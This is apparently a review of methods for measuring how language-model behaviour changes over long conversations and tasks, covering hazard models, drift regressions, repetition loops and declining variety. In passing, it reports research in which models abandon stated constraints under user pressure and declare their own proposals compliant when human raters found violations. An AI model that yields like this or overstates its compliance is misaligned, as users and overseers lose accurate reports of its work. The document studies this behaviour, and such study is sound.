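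The same ambiguity affects research on how AI agents fail at long tasks. Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed data from the evaluation group METR using the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), where t is elapsed time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. At a k of 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time t doubles. Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up an earlier proposal that the hazard is constant.

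Hamilton suggests that agents may get better at overcoming problems as they work through a task. But Hamilton infers the hazard from success rates on tasks of different lengths, and acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in these data. Tasks of the same length may also differ in difficulty for an agent, and a mixture of such tasks could give a k below 1 even if no agent became more reliable during a task.

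### Three hazard shapes in a waiting task

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies survival analysis to a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model had to answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ended the run. The paper covers 84,540 runs across eight models and 64 combinations of conditions. The conditions varied the age of the character the model played, how much that character craved marshmallows, whether the model saw what its peers did, and whether it had to ask itself questions before deciding.

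About 6% of the runs ended at the first step, and roughly 17% ended with the model eating at some point. To measure what affected the timing, the researchers fitted a hazard regression:

log-odds of eating at step t = baseline for step t + effects of the conditions

The baseline can take any shape over the 20 steps, and each condition raises or lowers it by the same amount at every step. Playing a child multiplied the odds of eating at any step by 8.65 compared with playing an adult, and playing a senior multiplied them by 5.6. A craving for marshmallows roughly quadrupled the odds compared with no stated preference, while seeing peers made no detectable difference.

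A regression of this form can't show whether a condition matters more at some steps than at others. Letting the effects vary by step would show this and help test explanations. For example, if the model keeps waiting because its earlier "I wait" replies make another one more likely, rewriting those replies should have a larger effect at step 15 than at step 3.

The researchers plotted the hazards by model and found three shapes. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, with most of the risk in the first two or three minutes (each step represented a minute). Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early spike and a second rise between minutes 14 and 19. The grouping is rough, since the paper puts Qwen3-235B in the flat group in one place and in the early-spike group in another.

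The early spike has at least two possible explanations. Because the hazards combine runs with different characters, models playing impulsive children could have eaten at once, leaving mostly patient characters behind. Or each "I wait" in the context could have made the next one more likely, which would be feedback amplification. Removing the characters flattened the spike, as one would expect if it came from mixing them. But this doesn't rule out feedback, because models without a character rarely ate even at the start, so their hazard couldn't fall much. Estimating the hazard within a single combination of model and conditions would be a better test.

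The late rise can't come from a mixture of constant hazards, so something must have changed during those runs. The history grew longer, but the messages also included how many of the 20 minutes had passed. An experimenter could separate these two possible causes by giving the model a short history and telling it that 17 minutes had passed.

The models' own explanations don't settle the matter. Fatigue or boredom accounted for 19.7% of the reasons given for eating in the last minutes, compared with 10.6% overall. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing how people write about waiting rather than running out of any real resource. They also note that a model can hardly mention a long wait before it has happened.

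### Steps and slopes

Repeated scores also show how much of a change happens at once. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models write research proposals for 38 briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. In one condition, the user kept pressing for changes, such as more novelty, while in a control condition the user only wrote "Continue." Claude Opus 4.6 scored the proposals from 0 to 4 on how well they met the constraints.

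For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kruthof had every one of the first five turns scored, with 38 runs per condition, and calculated

step share = (change from turn 1 to turn 2) / (change from turn 1 to turn 5)

Under pressure, Flash-Lite's score fell by 0.39 points by turn 2 and 0.45 by turn 5, a step share of 88%, compared with 25% for a steady decline. GPT-5.4's score barely moved, and neither model's score dropped in the control condition. Kruthof calculated the share only where the total change was clearly different from zero, which is sensible because dividing by a change close to zero could give almost any number.

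Averaging across runs can make sudden changes at different turns look gradual, but it can't make steady declines look like a sharp drop at turn 2. So most of Flash-Lite's decline must have happened at that turn in the individual runs too.

The drop came with the user's first request for changes, so it looks like a response to the latest message. Strong feedback would have produced more of the decline later. In the earlier equation for damped feedback, the step share over these turns is 1 / (1 + g + g² + g³), where g is how much carries over from one turn to the next. A share of 88% gives a g of about 0.12. This estimate is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the change after turn 2 runs from a fall of 0.16, which would give a g of about 0.3, to a rise of 0.05.

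The proposals' unnecessary complexity followed a different course in the same conversations, rising by 1.13 points at turn 2 and by another 0.51 by turn 5, averaged over the two models. The continued rise could come from feedback, but the user had also asked for additional components. Kruthof describes the results without claiming to have found the mechanism.

### Does a trajectory return to an equilibrium?

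Some researchers have looked for a settling level by testing whether high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far models drifted from a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, they gave both models the same history and calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline for about ten turns.

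The divergence did not grow without limit. To find where it settled, the researchers regressed each change on the current level:

D(next) − D = a + b·D

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. Its expected change is zero at D = −a/b, which the researchers took as the equilibrium. They interpreted the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force. In the reminder condition, they restated the original goal at set turns.

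| Model | Condition | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

However, a negative slope appears even when nothing pulls the divergence back. Suppose D is a constant plus independent noise e at each turn. An unusually high value will usually be followed by a lower one. The change from one turn to the next is e(next) − e, and its covariance with e is minus the variance of e, so the slope is exactly −1. The change has twice the variance of e, so the correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71, and R² is 0.5. The results for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders are almost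 exactly what independent noise would produce.

In the damped-feedback model, x(next) = a + g·x, so the slope b equals g − 1. A slope of −0.2 would mean that 80% of a deviation carries over to the next turn. With a slope of −1, none of it does, so the "equilibrium" is just the average level and there is no gradual return to explain. The slope of −2.44 would even imply instability. A deviation of 1 from the supposed equilibrium would become −1.44 at the next turn and about +2.1 at the turn after that, and it would keep growing.

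Short series make the estimated slope too negative on average. A standard approximation for the bias in g is −(1 + 3g)/n, where n is the number of changes. The rank correlations reported in *Drift No More?* are all values that seven pairs of numbers can produce, which suggests that each regression used the seven changes in one eight-turn trajectory. With seven changes and a true g of 0.5, the average estimate of g would be about 0.14, so the slope would average about −0.86 instead of −0.5. Even a random walk, which has no equilibrium, would give an average slope of roughly −0.6.

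Deliberately starting conversations at different levels would be more informative. The experimenter could plant early replies that diverge a lot from the reference in half of the runs and very little in the other half, then give both halves the same messages. If the values are independent from turn to turn, the difference between the halves should disappear at once. Under damped feedback, it should shrink by a constant factor each turn, and under lock-in, part of it should remain. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate each run's own average from a few turns.

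The evidence about reminders is stronger than the evidence for a restoring force, but it is mixed. In the customer task, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in all three models, and an automated judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for two models but rose for Llama 3.1 70B. A control message of the same length that doesn't restate the goal would help show whether the reminder's content matters. Reminders could lower average divergence even if there is no equilibrium, just as an instruction in a single-turn prompt can.

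### Thresholds, ceilings and bounded scales

The choice of scale can also create a curve's shape. Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs (1957), in *Learning curves*, warned that an arbitrary cutoff on a continuous score can constrain the shape of a learning curve and mislead researchers about its cause. Suppose the average flattery score rises by 0.5 points every turn, and scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the share of replies that count as flattering under two cutoffs.

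| Turn | Cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 1% |
| 2 | 69% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 31% |
| 6 | 99% | 69% |
| 8 | Nearly 100% | 93% |

The underlying score rises in a straight line, but the shape of the curve depends on the cutoff. With the lower cutoff, the curve slows from the start, as expected from exhaustion with independent draws, while with the higher one it accelerates and then levels off, as expected from logistic feedback. The experimenter should therefore keep the continuous scores where possible and check whether the conclusion holds with a different cutoff.

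A score with a ceiling can hide gradual change. In Kruthof's study, a proposal got the top score of 4 if it clearly respected every constraint, however little room it had to spare. If a model used 60% of the allowed budget at turn 1 and 95% at turn 5, its score could stay at 4 throughout, then drop suddenly once it went over budget. GPT-5.4 stayed near 3.9 under pressure, but it could still have been slowly losing margin. Tracking how much of the budget it used at each turn would show whether it was.

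The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no maximum, so a few tokens can dominate it. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it one in a million, that token alone adds about 6.6. The average divergence in the customer task was between 5.8 and 6.9. The researchers also reported the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. A plateau would be inevitable near that limit, but the reported values of 0.21 to 0.25 are well below it.

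Distance from the opening message is particularly likely to level off. Once a conversation has moved to a subject unrelated to that message, moving to another barely increases the distance, so a conversation that keeps changing subject can appear to have settled. The experimenter should also measure the distance between turns that are, say, five apart, which should become small if the conversation has settled but stay large if it is still changing subject.

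### Errors by automated judges

Language models often score the replies, because people can't read thousands of them. A judge that is equally strict at every turn shifts the whole curve but doesn't change its slope. In Kruthof's study, GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about 0.54 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did. The gap was about the same with and without pressure, so both judges' scores fell by a similar amount under pressure.

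They disagreed much more about the share of runs that fell short of full compliance, because many scores were close to that cutoff. Under pressure, GPT-5.4's own proposals fell short in 8% of runs when Claude Opus 4.6 scored them, but in 42% when GPT-5.4 did.

Agreement between automated judges also doesn't show that they are right. On 67 runs that people also scored, the human scores were 1.11 points lower under pressure than for single replies, while the automated scores were only 0.42 points lower. Human raters found a violated constraint in 30 of 109 runs, and the automated score indicated one in only 5 of those 30. Unlike the raters, the judge saw the checklist in which a model declared its own proposal compliant, which may have influenced its scores. An experimenter should have people rate replies from both early and late turns, in case the judge's errors change over the conversation.

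Small error rates add up when the outcome is the first occurrence of a behavior. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of replies, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one reply in 33% of 20-turn conversations. The false events would also have a constant hazard, so they could look like a real tendency to yield that stays the same from turn to turn. Having a second judge confirm each event would reduce the problem.

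The turns must also be comparable. In Kruthof's pressure runs, the score for considering alternatives was 1.42 points higher at turn 6 than at turn 5, but at turn 6 the model had to write a final proposal with set sections, so Kruthof warns against comparing that score across the two turns. An experimenter who ignored the change in format could mistake the increase for a late recovery.

### Unfinished runs and the unit of analysis

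Some conversations end early because of a software error, a length limit or a refusal. Suppose the answer changes at turn 1 in 10 of 100 conversations, 30 others then stop for unrelated reasons, and the answer changes at turn 2 in 12 of the remaining 60. Counting all 100 conversations gives a 22% change rate, which treats the 30 unfinished ones as if their answers would not have changed. Dropping those 30 gives 22 out of 70, or 31%. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. The hazard, or the share of remaining answers that change at a given turn, is 10% at turn 1 and 20% at turn 2, so the method estimates that 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of answers stay the same through both turns and 28% change.

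This works only if the conversations that stopped were no more or less likely to change than the rest. The assumption fails if the behavior ends the conversation, as when a repetition loop uses up the length limit. The experimenter should record why each conversation stopped and treat endings caused by the behavior as separate outcomes.

Length limits can affect results even when a run continues. In Kruthof's study, 221 of 304 Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs had at least one message cut off, so Kruthof repeated some of them with a higher limit. Of the repeated runs, 66% fell short of full compliance under pressure, compared with 75% of the original runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The cutoffs had evidently not made the model look much better than it was.

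Another common mistake is to count every turn as an independent observation. Fifty conversations of 20 turns contain 1,000 replies, but replies in the same conversation tend to be alike. If any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent replies is

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

An analysis that assumed 1,000 independent observations would make the standard error of the average more than three times too small. To avoid this, the experimenter can calculate one number per conversation, such as its slope or onset time, and compare those numbers. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of whole conversations, not individual turns, to measure how much the result varies.

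Sometimes even the conversation is too small a unit to resample. If 1,000 conversations start from only 20 questions, the results may depend on those questions, so the experimenter should resample the questions. Kruthof adjusted for this by grouping runs that used the same brief. In the marshmallow experiment, some models saw what their peers had done, so those runs could influence one another.

### Predicting later turns

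It is better to fit each curve to the early turns and predict the later ones, because a close fit to the turns used to choose a curve is not a severe test. For example, if a habit appears in 10% of replies at turn 0 and 15% at turn 2, a logistic curve through both points predicts 53% at turn 10, while an exponential approach to 100% through the same points predicts 32%.

The experimenter should also compare both curves with simple predictions, such as that the rate will stay where it was at the last observed turn. If a logistic curve doesn't predict better than that, its parameters mean little. Held-out later turns only test whether a curve extrapolates within the same conversations, so the experimenter should also set aside some whole conversations whose questions weren't used to fit the curve. The same approach can test a claim that the variety of a model's ideas plateaus, by predicting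 the plateau's level from the early rounds.

The METR data show how much can depend on turns or tasks that nobody has measured well. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and each fitted better for seven models. But Ord points out that the curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below 99%. Telling them apart would take many runs on very easy tasks, and Hamilton estimates that detecting a difference between failure rates this low would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

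## What the onset and growth of repetition loops reveal

Repetition loops are the easiest of the four behaviors to study over time because experimenters can count repeats without an automated judge and put as many copies of a sentence in the context as they need. This has let researchers study what starts a loop separately from what sustains it.

### Repeated text becomes more likely

The feedback account goes back to Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes by searching for the continuation with the highest overall probability. GPT-2 soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred in the context, which they called a positive feedback loop. This held for the vast majority of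 phrases they tried, including random ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this growth in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, then took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one up to 100 times in a row in the context and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy until it leveled off.

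When a sentence had a higher initial probability, repetition raised that probability faster and to a higher ceiling. A logistic curve with a fixed growth rate and ceiling can't describe this, because a higher starting value would only shift the curve earlier. The result also helps explain why loops are so common at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the top-scoring token. This tends to produce likely sentences, which repetition strengthens most.

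In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" to LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Random strings also approached a probability of 1 in the models the team tested, though the effect had been weaker in Xu's model. The team suggests the difference may come from their models being larger and trained on far more data.

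Adding copies also makes the context longer, but length alone would not explain the rise. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues kept only two tokens of each string and replaced all the others with new random ones in every copy. A few copies raised the probability of the second token from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when they were further apart. A longer context would not by itself make that particular token more likely than the tens of thousands of others in the vocabulary.

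These experiments show how a model responds to copies that someone else planted. For a loop to form, decoding also has to keep selecting the repeat. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and each has the same probability of matching the earlier copy.

| Probability of each token | Chance of another full copy | Expected number of further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 4.5 |
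| 0.999 | 98% | 50 |

At temperature zero, the model would repeat the sentence forever in all three cases, because the repeated token always has the top score. With sampling, only the last case looks much like a loop. Small gains in probability near 1 therefore matter a lot. They would be almost invisible on an ordinary probability plot, but a log-odds scale would show them.

### Copying from context

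Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut. If the context contains "I love oranges" and then "I love" again, the model can copy "oranges" without working out what is likely to come next. Researchers have found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, do roughly this. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that one kind, the "induction head", finds earlier occurrences of the current token, which lets the model repeat whatever followed them. Induction heads may also help models learn from examples in a prompt, so removing them could do more harm than good.

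Copying also helps predict ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. Part of this trend may come from pooling different words, since a word that has appeared ten times is often a common one such as "the". But an unusual name that has appeared five times is also likely to return, because the article is probably about that person. A model trained to predict such text should learn to expect repetition to continue.

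More training can reverse this tendency. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed the probability of each token toward half its value in the previous copy. Afterwards, the probability of a repeated sentence fell rapidly with each copy, so this kind of model can avoid growth. When the training examples were at most 150 tokens long, though, the probability eventually began to rise again in longer repetitions. The share of duplicate sentences in the model's output at temperature zero dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. As with the penalty on recent words in speech models, the drop in duplicates is weak evidence that feedback caused the loops.

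The evidence for particular copying circuits is less consistent. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the locations of induction heads with those of neurons involved in repetition. The two peaked in some of the same layers of Gemma-2B, but they did not align strongly in a Pythia model or a LLaMA model.

Planted repetition may also differ from loops that arise naturally. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon found that the two kinds share a mechanism, which sets in later in natural loops, but that each also depends on its own attention heads. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, natural loops emerge very early in training and have no dedicated circuit. The model's attention instead collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. The curves from planted copies may therefore be a better description of how an established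 loop grows than of how a natural one begins.

### What starts a loop

Pipis and colleagues studied natural loops in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. They gave the models problems from a high-school mathematics competition and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if the same long run of text (a "30-gram") appeared at least 20 times. These are some of the results at temperature zero.

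| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 4% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose, and larger models in the same family looped less. The most informative comparison is between the OpenThinker3 models and QwQ-32B, the teacher whose solutions they learned from. The students looped more than the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

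Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest. The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to give it, which happened more on easy problems. One of them had received a modest amount of additional reinforcement learning, but the two looped at almost the same rate (45% with it and 43% without).

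Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a maze-like task to show how errors in learning could cause loops. A path leads from the start to a junction with five corridors, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, a walker stepped toward the goal 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right corridor is hard. A model that can't tell the corridors apart will divide the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely single action, so at temperature zero the model keeps walking between the start and the junction.

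The trained models did roughly this. At temperature zero, they reached the goal in only 5% of mazes, although picking a corridor at random would succeed in 20%. In mazes with shorter corridors, where the right choice was easier to learn, the loops disappeared. Sampling also shortened the loops in the harder mazes, but it gave the model no information about which corridor to take. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong corridors, the model's walks at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

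The right corridor was just as hard to identify on the first visit, so repertoire exhaustion does not explain the loop. In the version with exploration, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant from one visit to the next. A model can therefore get stuck in a loop without feedback from earlier repetitions, as long as repeating is its top choice every time.

In a second version of the maze, the training walks chose a corridor at random on each visit and returned to the start after a dead end. The model should have given each corridor a probability of 20%. Instead, it slightly favored some corridors, and its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature zero, even this slight preference sent it down the same dead end repeatedly.

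Feedback could explain this persistence, because the model can read which corridor it took before. Pipis and colleagues therefore checked the model's second choice, which it never takes at temperature zero. That choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, far more often than chance. Much of the persistence therefore did not depend on the model having taken the corridor. The top choice repeated even more often, so feedback may also have contributed. Because the model's errors were small, sampling worked much better here than in the first maze and raised the success rate from 44% to about 99%.

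### What sustains a loop

A loop can become harder to leave once it has started. In two loops from the smaller OpenThinker3 model, the probability of the top-scoring token climbed toward 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this growth in the first maze by replacing 0.1% of the training examples with walks that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. In most runs, the probability of going back rose toward 1 over repeated visits.

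Bayes' rule shows why so few looping examples can be enough. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the junction with probability 0.7 and back again with probability 0.3, so it completes a round trip with probability 0.21. A looping walk always completes the round trip, so each one multiplies the odds that the walk is looping by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. An ideal predictor, given how the examples were produced, would assign going back a probability of 30% on the first visit to the junction, 32% after two round trips, 60% after four and 96% after six.

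The extra examples made loops much more persistent. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and the success rate fell from 20% to 10%. In the second maze, similar growth required 1% of looping examples. The probability of the most-visited corridor then rose from 21% on the first visit to 80% on the tenth. Runs that lasted until the tenth visit had also started at 21%, so the rise was not merely due to less loop-prone runs ending earlier.

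Pipis and colleagues also tested whether the student's text could make its teacher loop. They cut off the student's solution to the letter-pairing problem just before its final loop and had each model continue it five times at temperature zero. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. In another problem, they made the cut after the student had already repeated several mistakes and entered its final loop. From there, both models looped in all five continuations. At a temperature of 0.7, the teacher made progress in 34 of 50 continuations, compared with 10 of 50 for the student. These are only two problems, but they suggest that earlier text can keep a model looping even if it seldom starts a loop itself, and that how easily a loop ends still depends on the model.

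### Separating causes by their timing

Kim and colleagues' study of speech models gives the clearest example of using onset times to separate causes. Long conversations with these models broke down into repetition, prolonged silence and gibberish. Two of the models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, have a sliding attention window, so they can use only about the last four minutes of a conversation. When the window is full, each new entry replaces the oldest.

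A longer window should delay a failure caused by the loss of the model's early entries, but it should matter much less if the model's own recent words cause the failure. Kim and colleagues found that each additional minute of window delayed silence by about 1.6 minutes and gibberish by about 2.7 minutes. The onset of repetition varied widely and showed no clear relation to the window. Gibberish followed the same pattern when the models heard only silence, so it did not depend on what the other speaker said.

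The spread in onset times between runs fits the same division. In Moshi's 40 replayed conversations, gibberish began after 13.3 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 minutes. Repetition occurred in 26 of them and began after 19.6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 minutes. Onset times should be similar across runs if a failure depends on how often the window has turned over, but vary widely if it builds on chance repetitions.

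Kim and colleagues then looked for the entry whose absence caused the gibberish. Keeping the first entry in memory prevented gibberish in every run they tested, while keeping any other single early entry failed in at least one run. They think the models never learned to work without a first entry because every training example starts with one.

One experiment tested repetition in PersonaPlex and Moshi by inserting the word "purple" varying numbers of times. Neither model said the word without an insertion. After 32 insertions, "purple" made up 28% of PersonaPlex's words over the next 20 seconds, while in Moshi it stayed below 10% however many times it was inserted. Feedback therefore seems considerably stronger in PersonaPlex.

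They also found that the word that dominated each of PersonaPlex's loops had been getting more common before the loop began. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the word after seeing the loop. Any word chosen for being common late in a run will tend to have become more common during the run.

The researchers based a fix on each diagnosis. They kept the first entry permanently in memory to stop gibberish and silence, and lowered the probability of recently used words to stop repetition. They tested the fixes separately and together on Moshi, using the same 40 conversations of up to an hour.

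| Fix | Runs with repetition | Runs with prolonged silence | Runs with gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep the first entry | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Penalize recent words | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The penalty had no effect on gibberish, which supports the idea that gibberish and repetition have different causes. But keeping the first entry in memory also prevented most of Moshi's repetition, even though the onset of repetition had shown no clear relation to the window. The onset times may have varied too much to show a relation, and the analysis pooled the two models. In PersonaPlex, 34 of 40 runs still became repetitive within 20 minutes when the first entry was kept. Losing that entry was apparently a major cause of repetition in Moshi but not in PersonaPlex.

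A standard penalty on recent words cut the number of repetitive PersonaPlex runs from 34 to 5 but raised the number with prolonged silence from 4 to 21, because saying nothing became relatively more likely. To correct this, Kim and colleagues kept the total probability of speaking constant and discouraged silence after a long pause. This left no repetitive runs and 5 silent ones after 20 minutes. But over the full replays, 19 of PersonaPlex's 40 runs still contained at least two minutes of near-silence, compared with 34 without the fixes. The model started speaking again in 18 of the 19, usually within about half a minute.

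The repetition counts are also somewhat too low, because they come from the text that the models produce alongside their speech. For Moshi's runs with both fixes, audio transcripts from one speech recognizer showed repetition in 2 runs, and those from another showed it in 8. Without the fixes, both sets of transcripts showed repetition in all 40 runs. The fixes still greatly reduced repetition, but did not eliminate it.

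### Rival accounts

The planted-copy experiments show that repeated text can make further repetition more likely. This effect doesn't require reward training, since it appeared in Xu's model and the original LLaMA models, which were trained only to predict text. Reward training could still make loops more or less common in chat models.

It is less clear why models acquire the tendency. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that repetition in the training data is the fundamental cause. They found that it correlated strongly with repetition in the output, and that loops became much rarer when they prevented a model from attending to some of the repeated words during training. They therefore interpret several earlier remedies as different ways of penalizing repetition in the data. This account competes with other explanations of where feedback comes from, but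 it is compatible with the existence of feedback. In the maze, a few looping examples in the training data made the loop strengthen.

Some repetition doesn't involve copying. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence 15 times, showing them only the latest version each time. The paraphrases settled into two-step cycles, in which each version closely resembled the one two steps earlier. In a sentence about the filibuster, GPT-4o-mini changed "safeguard" to "protection" and then back to "safeguard". The model could not have copied the earlier version, because that version was no longer in its context.

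Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, but a simpler explanation is that two sentences are each the model's most probable paraphrase of the other. The researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which made such a cycle more likely. The cycles persisted when the researchers alternated between four models, so the tendency toward certain phrasings seems to be common across models. An ordinary conversation could contain a similar cycle, and an experimenter who saw only the transcript might mistake it for copying.

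The hard-step account also remains plausible for loops in reasoning models. To test it, one could let a model repeat a passage ten times, then replace the last nine copies with varied text of the same length that makes no progress on the problem. If the copies were sustaining the loop, the model should be much less likely to return to the passage. If it returns just as often, the difficulty of the next step is probably sustaining the loop. A control could leave all ten copies in place but give the model a hint to make the next step easier.

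## What declining variety reveals about mode collapse

Mode collapse can be seen only by comparing many replies, whereas a repetition loop is visible in a single transcript. Such comparisons can make a model seem to be losing variety when its behavior hasn't changed. The easiest case to check involves no conversation: the experimenter sends the same request many times and clears the context each time, which prevents feedback from one reply to the next.

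### Repeats without a conversation

Lingo and Chhajer sent GPT-5-mini 200 separate requests for five items each. They compared the items with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted two items as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. For exam questions in biology and computer science, 34% of the questions from the last 50 requests were near-duplicates of a question from the first 50.

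Lingo and Chhajer describe this as a progressive loss of diversity, but the context was empty every time, so the model's probabilities stayed the same. The 34% measures how much two samples of 250 questions overlap. Counting in the other direction should show that about as many early questions have a near-duplicate among the late ones.

Independent draws can produce any amount of overlap, depending on the repertoire. With N equally likely items, the chance that a late item matches at least one of 250 early ones is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^250. Setting this equal to the observed overlap and solving for N gives the repertoire size that would produce it.

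| Subject | Late items that nearly duplicate early ones | Equally likely items that would give this overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable packaging ideas | 4% | 6,100 |
| Creative writing prompts | 8.4% | 2,800 |
| Exam questions | 34% | 600 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the packaging figure averaged 5.6% over three runs. If some items are more likely than others, the full repertoire must be larger than the last column suggests. This seems to be true of the packaging ideas. A thousand draws from 6,100 equally likely ideas would include about 80 repeats, but Lingo and Chhajer counted only 30. A few favorites that recur at a steady rate among a very large number of other ideas would fit both figures better.

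The distance from each new idea to the most similar earlier one also fell, from 1.0 to about 0.2 within 60 requests. Like the repeat rate, this distance tends to change as earlier ideas accumulate, even if the model stays the same. A simple baseline is to shuffle the order of the requests and recalculate the distances. If they fall in the same way, the collection of ideas has become more crowded but the model has not become less varied.

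### Small repertoires and underused ones

A model that keeps giving the same answers might have few others to give, or it might have many that it rarely uses. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* supports the second explanation. In the study, 19 models wrote prompts for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, and 16 of them wrote a poem for each prompt. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. The most common 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word use, counting each word once per poem. Yet even Qwen3 4B, which had the fewest rhymes, produced 9,817 different pairs of words that rhymed within two lines of each other.

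In a collection of 1,442 human poems, the most common 1% of words made up only 25% of all word use. This comparison is weak because the share depends on the size of the sample. In the earlier example of an endless list, 10,000 draws would contain about 140 distinct items, so the top 1% would be a single item that made up 61% of the draws. A million draws from the same list would contain about 1,400 distinct items, and the top 14 would make up 96% of the draws. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, so a fair comparison would use a random sample of 1,442 poems from each model. The human poems also covered a different mix of forms and topics.

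The long tail is also weaker evidence than it looks. Part of the variety came from the prompts, since a poem about prison calls for different words from one about bees. Some rare words were errors, such as "unwavsystem", apparently a failed attempt at "unwav'ring". Each model wrote only about 19 poems for any one form and topic, which is too few to measure its repertoire for a single request. That would require sending the same request thousands of times and estimating how many usable answers remain unseen.

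Changing the prompt gives more direct evidence. When Lingo and Chhajer listed recent ideas to avoid and categories the model had neglected, their duplicate filter rejected 11% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ideas, down from 30%. The weights were the same, so the model could produce more distinct ideas than it did without the lists.

### Asking for a distribution of answers

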